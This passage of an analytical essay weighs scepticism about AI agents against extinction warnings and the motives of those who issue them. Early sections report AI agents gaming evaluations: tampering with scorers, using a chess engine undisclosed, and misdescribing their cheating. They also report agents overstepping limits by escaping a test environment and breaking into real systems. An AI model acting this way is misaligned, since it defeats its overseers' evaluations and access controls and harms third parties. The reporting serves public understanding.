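An agent that tampers with its scorer does more than repeat its goal as text, since it has found a way to reach a definite result. But somebody else gave the agent its task in every scenario, so the figures don't show that any agent had a goal of its own. The deleted file might have been simple carelessness, which Burkov would have predicted. The wide range also suggests that LLMs don't inevitably cheat. After its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute similarly found that cheating depends substantially on training techniques and not just raw capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

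Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a test would measure its chess ability. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answers. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", Astra did not use the engine in any of five games. Explicit rules do not always work so well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models hacking exercises. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under stricter prompts.

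A misunderstanding is still a concern under Russell's argument, because he warns about goals that people have worded badly. An agent that has misunderstood its goal may also see nothing to report. When the British institute AISI asked models about their attempted cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

Agents also did harm outside the tests that summer. In July a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the InternetUA news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations.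 The company had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and a misconfiguration at a contractor gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security, but also to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task".

These incidents are the best evidence for Russell's reply, because the harm came from tasks that people had assigned. They fall far short of an attempt to take control of anything, and they give little support to Yudkowsky and Soares's further claim that training will produce goals nobody assigned.

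Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this assessment for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and their best guess was that it was correct. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light because it relied entirely on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

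METR's conclusion partly supports Burkov, who has always said that the models are less capable than their sellers claim. It doesn't support the agency argument. The reviewers did not find that the models had dangerous goals, but they did not attribute the low risk to an absence of goals either. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it has to be estimated again for each stronger model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

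## Whether the warnings serve the people who make them

Burkov uses his third argument, the argument from interests, against people who promise great things from AI. Other critics have used it against those who warn of extinction.

### What Burkov says about the sellers

On the Super Data Science Podcast, Krohn quoted Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called 2025 the year of AI agents, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, who had predicted that agents would take over the labour force. Burkov said that such people "don't speak of their heart". He said they represent companies that answer to shareholders and will make any legal statement that raises the share price.

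Huang gains directly, because agents run on Nvidia's chips. Investors who expect everyone to run agents soon conclude that companies must buy more chips or lose. Burkov said Salesforce once declared traditional software dead, and even used a logo with the word "software" crossed out, because it was selling software as an online service. Traditional software survived. Now, he said, Salesforce declares the online service dead and sells agents.

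Discussing forecasts about which professions AI would replace, Burkov told Pondering AI that chief executives and venture capitalists "just made them up". He was surprised that so few scientists objected. Besides himself, he could think of only Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

Burkov also considers how carefully people speak, and he doesn't dismiss everyone who is excited about agents. Another person on Krohn's list was Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Burkov said he respected Karpathy for describing what might happen without predicting that it would.

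Suppose you give a claim a 20% chance of being true. A speaker with nothing to gain would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from that speaker should raise your estimate to (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 67%. A chief executive whose company's share price depends on the claim might make it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% if it were false, so your estimate should rise only to about 21%. Burkov is right that the executive's word is almost no evidence for the claim, but it gives you no reason to go below 20%, so Burkov needs his technical arguments to show that a forecast is wrong.

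### The warnings and Burkov's silence about them

Since 2023, there have been several prominent warnings about AI:

- In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that it offered only rhetorical questions, such as whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us.
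- In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.
- Later that month, many AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who respected some of the signatories, answered in *Existential Risk?* that he didn't get it.
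- In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both put the chance of extinction above 95% if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.
- In October 2025, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it.
- In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on threats such as bioterrorism, with a warning that the world was "in peril", as Griffin reported in The Independent.
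- In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from the same company reached a far larger audience.

Burkov mentions none of the 2023 warnings in his interviews with Krohn and Nevala, which took place before the later warnings. It is unclear whether he reacted to any of the warnings on X or LinkedIn. There is therefore no basis for saying that he considers these warnings a sales technique.

Some critics say that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe raise money, win publicity or shape regulation in the companies' favour. Burkov accuses executives of seeking money and publicity, but by promising success. He doesn't say in either interview that they use warnings to shape regulation.

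### Money

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made the charge about money in *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025), on his blog MalwareTech. He compared AI companies with Tesla, which kept its investors for over a decade by repeatedly promising full self-driving cars the following year. In his view, executives who say they fear their product will kill everyone are doing the same thing as executives who boast about it, and all of it is "vapid bluster" to keep investors on board. But he admitted he couldn't tell how many of them believed what they said.

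A warning of extinction can attract investors if it also convinces them that the company could be worth much more. Suppose an investor comes to believe that the company will be worth twice as much as expected if all goes well, but that there is a 10% chance of extinction, which would make the shares worthless. The expected value of the shares is now 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 times what it was, so an investor who thinks only about money should buy more.

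There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon in September 2026 and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios, many people saw this as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given similar warnings for years, and the company has still raised many billions of dollars from private investors. So the warnings did not scare investors away, but nobody knows how much the company would have raised without them.

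Companies can also raise money without warning of catastrophe. The heads of Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta have mostly played down the risk of extinction, and investors have valued their companies at trillions of dollars. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He has played down the danger as OpenAI has grown and needed more capital. If warnings attracted investors, he would have had good reason to emphasize it instead.

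Anthropic's first years fit the charge better. Its early backers included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two wealthy technology founders who were already worried about AI, and they presumably preferred a company that shared their worry. But this would mean they took the warning seriously, which is different from the bluffing Hutchins describes.

### Publicity

In 2026, newspapers reported that Anthropic had called for a pause before humanity risked "losing control" of AI. The technology writer Karl Bode called the coverage "a lot of free marketing" in *Selling You The End Of The World*. He thought the company wanted people to believe its software was far more capable than it was. He also noted that Anthropic's post was mostly about software that can now build other software, so some of the alarm came from the press.

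Coxon's resignation drew even more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported 142 million views on X and described him as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. In a second article, Fortune (2026) suggested that the public was readier to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face and people were worried about jobs and data centres. The break-in is unlikely to have been a marketing decision.

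The attention also seems unlikely to have helped Anthropic. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, likened this to Taco Bell announcing a burrito by describing what it would do to your intestines. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a frequent critic of AI hype, found Hubinger's statements stunning and concluded that Anthropic's staff were claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction, which they might release by accident, and had no interest in stopping.

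A more plausible version of the charge is about reputation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She argues that its safety policy focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current models, such as ordinary chatbot errors. A company that looks careful may well win cautious customers, and talking about distant dangers costs less than fixing present ones. This motive explains a general concern for safety much better than it explains an employee's statement that the company has no plan.

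### Regulation

The Daily Wire concluded that the apparent self-sabotage was deliberate, calling the episode a successful "op" by a powerful corporation to increase government control of the economy. Axios reported that the warnings led many members of Congress to call for new rules, but this doesn't show that those rules would benefit Anthropic.

The usual explanation is that regulation costs small companies more than large ones and might ban open models, which anyone can download and run. Ng made this accusation in 2023. Burkov has not, but he has described circumstances that would create such a motive. He told Krohn that DeepSeek had wiped out an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic had held for two years. By his figures, DeepSeek charged about $2 per million output tokens for its open model, while OpenAI charged about $60 for a comparable model. A company facing that competitor could gain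 a great deal from a law against open models.

The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the charge very well. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian law whose main duties fall on large developers like itself. Of these companies, Anthropic had warned most loudly and was also the most willing to accept binding rules. A sceptic could still say that large companies support regulation in general so that they can help write a weak version of it. OpenAI's record is more consistent with that than Anthropic's.

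### Warners outside the companies

Many of the people who warn of extinction do not work for an AI company. The researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the "corporate PR stunt" story was demonstrably false because the concerns are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic. He granted that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thought they were mostly desperate, since they expected to build something that scared them and saw no way to stop the race on their own.

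Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with several people who are still worried, including Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo. Hinton gave up a job at Google and cited his departure as evidence against Ng's charge. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. These choices are good evidence of sincerity because people seldom give up money for a claim they think is false.

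People who warn about AI from outside the companies have interests too. Academics need grants, Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book, and their institute depends on donations. Some donors to AI safety also own shares in AI companies. One of them, Tallinn, has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe, so he can give more when the companies do well. These interests are much smaller than Nvidia's and often conflict with the warnings. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would hurt Tallinn's investments.

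Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* accepts that the people giving the warnings may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but argues that others with different intentions exploit them. If that is right, finding someone who profits from a warning doesn't show that the person who gave it was lying.

### When motives matter

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even if every executive who mentioned extinction did so to raise money, that would have no bearing on whether the danger is real. Their own case rests on claims about training, which anyone can examine without trusting Altman or Amodei.

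This is logically correct, but it works best when outsiders can examine the evidence, and often they can't. Fortune reported that critics complained Coxon gave no proof that anyone outside the companies could check. Much of what he knew came from inside two secretive laboratories. When we can't check the evidence, we have to decide how far to believe the speaker, and then it is reasonable to ask what he gains.

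Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", in a post that Newport quoted. If this is true, it may be because senior staff have seen the most evidence. But they also tend to own more shares, and people who already feared AI may have joined early and been promoted. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke supports the last of these. He argues that the staff sincerely believe their warnings, and he knows the culture many of them come from, having read all of Yudkowsky's million-word *Sequences* and spent years on LessWrong. He is undecided about whether the warnings are right. He thinks agents' current behavior seems to vindicate many of the early worries, but he still finds the idea of an apocalypse too silly to believe.

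Reassurances deserve the same suspicion as warnings. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and METR, which broadly agreed, had to rely on the company's own report. Nvidia's chief executive, Burkov's main example of a biased speaker, gains when people expect a lot from AI and loses if governments restrict it. If we discount his promises about agents for this reason, we should also discount his assurances that the technology won't kill us.

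### Burkov's own interests

Burkov sells books through his own publishing company, and his attacks on hype help him keep a large audience. His strong opinions may also help him sell more books than a milder sceptic would. His claim that agents "won't fly" surprised Krohn enough to become a main topic of the podcast, and Krohn promoted the episode by giving away five copies of Burkov's new book.

But his interests don't all favour scepticism. His latest book teaches people how language models work, and it is marketed on the claim that they need this knowledge because the models are transforming office work. If everyone decided LLMs were useless, he would lose readers. He gains when people think the technology is important and most of what they hear about it is wrong, which is also what he says. This doesn't make him insincere, and whether his predictions about agents were right doesn't depend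 on how many books they helped him sell.

The podcast shows that a financial interest doesn't always determine what people say. Krohn broadcast Burkov's attack on Nvidia's CEO even though the sponsor that day was the Dell AI Factory with Nvidia.

LeCun, one of the two scientists Burkov praised for speaking out, was working for Meta, which spent billions on LLMs. He has since left to found a company that develops an alternative, so he now stands to gain if investors lose faith in LLMs. He had been making the same technical objections for years before he left.
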